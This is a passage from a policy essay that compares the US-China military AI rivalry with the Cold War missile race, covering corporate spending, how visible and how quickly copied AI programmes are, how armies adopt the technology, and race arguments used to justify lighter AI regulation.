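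A fairer comparison would count only the civilian spending that helps armed forces, but nobody publishes that share. If it were 1 percent, it would be about $7 billion in 2026. If American military AI makes up 1 percent of the defence budget, as Scharre has estimated, it costs roughly $10 billion. So the civilian contribution could be about as large as the military one even if nearly all the data centres had no military value.

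The companies have strong commercial reasons to spend that don't depend on military rivalry with China. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes how Google added AI to its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, although this made search less profitable. Google feared falling behind other companies. Microsoft had reason to spend because sales at its cloud computing division had grown by 48 percent in a year.

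Commercial competition is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the pace of frontier models. It leaves less for military rivalry to explain than in the missile race, when a contractor such as Convair could keep a project alive with its own money but needed Air Force funding to build the missile. Funding for products with no civilian buyers, such as software that guides a missile through its last few seconds, still depends on what a government fears.

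Private funding also makes the pace of AI development depend on investors. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion in cash left after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were short by $45.2 billion a year later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026 after its results disappointed investors.

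If investors stopped funding frontier models, development could slow even when the rivalry was most tense. Governments might then replace some of the money, and rivalry would matter much more than it does now. Rendall and colleagues report that the US Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended something similar in 2024, a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people across most tasks.

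### What rivals can see

American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, and its power lines and cooling equipment give some idea of how much computing it contains. But a photograph cannot show whether the computers are being used to process insurance claims or to plan an air campaign.

Inspecting a large AI model would give away much more than inspecting a nuclear power station. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that an inspector could visit a power station and learn very little about the country's conventional forces. AI could also make some weapons look more like civilian equipment. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship.

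Vaynman and Volpe also show that visibility depends partly on policy. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while space rockets still stood above ground. The two became easy to tell apart because governments wanted missiles that could survive an attack. Governments could also make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware, but they would have to accept that rivals could recognise it.

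Frontier models are easier to assess than most Cold War weapons. Researchers can pay to use many of the American ones and can download many of the Chinese ones. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI does not yet have the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear race. But outsiders cannot easily see how armed forces have adapted the models, or whether the adapted versions work.

This should make close action and reaction less common, because a ministry cannot respond to a system it doesn't know about. But a ministry may also never discover that its fears were wrong. Satellite photographs helped end the missile gap scare, but no photograph could do the same for a supposed gap in targeting software. Fear of a rival might therefore keep raising military AI budgets for longer than it raised missile budgets, even though the spending would match the rival's actual programme less closely.

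### How quickly rivals can copy

The first Soviet atomic bomb copied an American design that spies had supplied, but the Soviet Union tested it four years after the first American test. Soviet engineers needed time to build reactors and make plutonium. A developer copying an AI model needs expensive computers, but it can often rent them or use ones it already has.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI disappear within months, citing a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. But that gap is in test scores, which are a poor guide to how long China needs to catch up. Still, the longest estimate for 2026 put China only a year behind, whereas the American lead in land-based MIRVs lasted five years.

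Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that military AI will spread faster the more closely it resembles civilian AI. Software that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as Project Maven, an American programme to identify objects in drone video. Many countries could copy such applications, so the first to have one would not keep its advantage for long. Horowitz expects slower spread and a longer-lasting advantage where the most useful algorithms come from military laboratories, or where only the richest companies and countries can afford the computing power. The enormous data-centre budgets of 2026 make this cost barrier look more likely for frontier models than it did in 2018, though much less so for software in drones.

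Fast copying gives a government less reason to spend money on inventing something first. In Koubi's model this reduces effort only slightly, so rivals would still have reason to invent. Fast copying probably affects fielding more, because a rival that quickly approves a slightly worse copy could put it into service first.

### Whether the race has a finish line

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, everyone knew who had put the first satellite into orbit. In Koubi's model, the race similarly ends when one state completes the weapon. AI development has few such clear endpoints. Economists treat great scope for continual improvement as part of what makes something a general-purpose technology, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power*. A ministry that gets a better targeting program before its rival may lead only until the next version.

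Military AI development has no end point, so the leader gains less from rushing and the laggard has less reason to panic or give up. But neither side can ever safely stop. Such rivalry should produce steady spending over many years more often than a crash programme.

Superintelligence might be an exception, giving the AI race a finish line. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems might help build better ones, which would do the same in turn, quickly turning a small lead into a decisive one. President Trump has also expressed the idea of a finish line, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

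James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that even an AI far ahead of its rivals could safely disarm a nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from outside networks. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and it might lose several cities if it made one mistake. Fearon's argument seems strong for the near future, though it is hard to know what a superintelligent system could do.

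Governments' views on this question can affect their budgets before it is settled. Leaders who believe that the first superintelligence will decide the rivalry have reason to concentrate on invention, and to hurry as superintelligence seems to get closer, while those who think AI will improve for decades have more reason to spend on training and equipment.

The nuclear competition as a whole had no finish line either. The United States won the race to the atomic bomb in 1945 and was soon working on hydrogen bombs, then missiles, then MIRVs. The contrast with AI is therefore sharpest for single weapons, the subject of Koubi's model.

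### Whether invention or adoption holds armies back

Like Scharre, Horowitz compares AI to electricity. He calls AI an enabling technology and argues that how much an army gains from it depends on whether the army can reorganise to use it.

Horowitz uses the aircraft carrier as a warning to countries that lead in technology. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy, the world's best at fighting with battleships, at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. Horowitz theorizes that new ways of fighting spread more slowly when they are expensive, when they change what a service sees as its main task, or when they threaten its most respected members, such as fighter pilots.

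Ding and Dafoe use electricity to show how long the process can take. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came after they reorganised so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces likewise spent decades applying electricity to radio, searchlights, submarines and gun aiming.

Ding and Dafoe also find that armies depend on civilian industry for this kind of change. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but Russia had too few electrical engineers and factories to keep up with Britain across its forces. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether Russia was slow to adopt every new technology, they compare its record on electricity with its record on submarines, a much narrower technology.

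Their argument contradicts part of Horowitz's. He thinks commercial AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. They reply that getting one application does not give a country the engineers and companies it needs to use the technology everywhere. Both could be right, because a weaker army might copy a drone's target recognition in weeks and still be unable to maintain AI in its supply system, radios and hospitals.

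If adoption holds armies back more than invention does, rivalry should matter most at the fielding stage. Milner and Solstad's findings on adoption support this. But a foreign threat cannot quickly produce thousands of trained engineers, and it may even reduce their number if a government responds by turning away foreign students.

Jeffrey Ding applied the same reasoning to whole economies in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, no matter who invented it. Japan led several electronics industries in the 1980s, but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and stayed ahead. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it has a broader base of people with the right skills.

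In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits arrive too late to guide politicians. Ding answers that researchers can spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. Such methods may be enough to identify AI as a general-purpose technology, but they do not predict whether armies will need five years or thirty to use it well.

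Drezner's complaint that the book leaves out politics matters more for the effect of rivalry. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen take it further, asking whether technology sometimes spreads because a country already has geopolitical ambitions, and whether wars come before that spread. If so, rivalry helps cause the adoption that Ding explains mainly by education and training. Sweden's railways, which parliament funded soon after the Crimean War began, fit their suggestion well. Ding accepts that the politics behind these institutions need more study.

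David Kang disputes the lesson from Japan because he thinks its population was too small for its economy ever to match America's, which would make the slow spread of computers there less important. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 percent for China's now. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it concerns economic size and is little evidence about armed forces, since a country could fall behind in office software and still build excellent autonomous submarines.

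AI may not spread as slowly as electricity did. An army can install software without rebuilding its bases, and Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that AI will speed its own spread by replacing workers. The Pentagon says it brought a version of Gemini into use within four days, which suggests that installation can be quick. It takes longer to decide which tasks to trust to the model, retrain staff and change plans to suit it. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed the book, asks whose measures count when a state declares that people have taken up a technology. A ministry that tallies accounts or licences could easily mistake installation for full adoption.

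### The race argument in civil AI policy

Rivalry can also affect military AI indirectly, through the laws that govern civilian companies. If fear of China leads to subsidies, lighter regulation or faster building permits, frontier models may improve sooner even if no military leader asks for it, and armed forces may eventually adapt them.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. OpenAI and Google also cited international competition when they advised the government on AI policy that spring. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

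In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race* and ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Subsidies had begun earlier with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. Its backers cited competition with China and the chip shortages of the pandemic.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, regulation slows companies substantially, and being ahead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The second matters most for pace. If regulation hardly slows companies, removing it will do little to speed them up, and this part of the indirect route will have little effect.

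Much of the research behind Abiri's view of regulation concerns environmental rules. One review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. This is useful evidence about factories, but a rule requiring three months of testing before release could delay an AI model by three months. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. The four American companies' plans for 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim as a generalization, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

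The companies' spending suggests that they would have moved nearly as fast without the race argument. Congress rejected the ban on state laws in 2025, so companies still faced the threat of fifty different sets of rules. Yet the four largest investors raised their quarterly capital spending by 84 percent over the following year. The $39 billion chip subsidy was large by government standards, but the four companies now spend that much in less than three weeks. The subsidy may have influenced where companies built chip factories more than how much computing they bought.

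Permits could matter more, because construction is a constraint. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A company in that position has the money and the customers, so an earlier federal permit might let it open a data centre sooner. But it may also have to wait for local approval, transformers, chips or a connection to the electricity grid.

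The effect of the race argument is also hard to isolate because most companies would want looser rules and faster permits anyway. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. Citing a threat from China may have won votes that an appeal to profit would not have. Fear of economic decline can also build support for such policies without a military rival. In April 2025 the European Commission promised to make the European Union a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness, although the EU and the United States are not preparing for war with each other.

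Rivalry does not always lead to lighter rules. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China used its campaign against large internet platforms to push them towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. A Chinese company could therefore face stricter enforcement in its old business and encouragement in its new one, both to strengthen the country. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, which a government determined to win a race above all else would probably not have done.

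Any speed gained this way reaches armed forces late. Suppose faster permits bring a new frontier model forward by two months. If an army needs a year to adapt each model, it still gets the adapted version two months sooner. But if it updates its software only once a year, it may get that version at the same time as before, or a year earlier if the two months let it make an update it would otherwise have missed. The benefit would usually depend more on the army's own timetable than on how quickly Washington issues permits.

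### What the comparison still explains

People who compare AI with missiles can answer that the comparison depends more on how governments behave than on the technology. Officials feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and MIRV kept its support after the American government had lost one of its main reasons for wanting it. Those mistakes came from fear, poor information and organisations protecting their work, all of which are also present in the Pentagon and the Chinese military.

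Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that what leaders believe about advanced AI will affect the risk of war, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it expected the rival to gain a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon was possible. The same belief could instead lead the government to start a crash programme, which is probably more likely because it is much less dangerous than an attack.

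Misread intelligence could be a bigger problem with AI than it was with missiles. Later photographs could disprove an overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles. But a report that Chinese drones can coordinate an attack without human help might describe a laboratory test, a staged demonstration or a system in service, and officials who want money for an American version have little reason to choose the least alarming interpretation.

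The Cold War comparison partly holds for the survival of weak programmes. It fits drones and battle-management software with a military budget much better than the frontier models they may use. Like MIRV, these programmes have a contractor, a service that has planned around them and members of Congress with jobs to defend, all of whom protect them from cancellation. A company that loses money on an AI product may cancel it within months, and the military then loses that model whether or not it still wants it.

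Companies are a stronger source of exaggeration about AI than they were about missiles. Mueller advises the country that leads in AI not to oversell its military potential, because doing so could frighten a rival into action. He doubts that the US government could follow this advice even if it wanted to, because companies that need investors have strong reasons to make large claims about AI. Convair and its competitors also gained from alarm about Soviet missiles, but they were trying to persuade one customer in Washington. When an AI company talks up its next model to raise money, its claims also reach Beijing.
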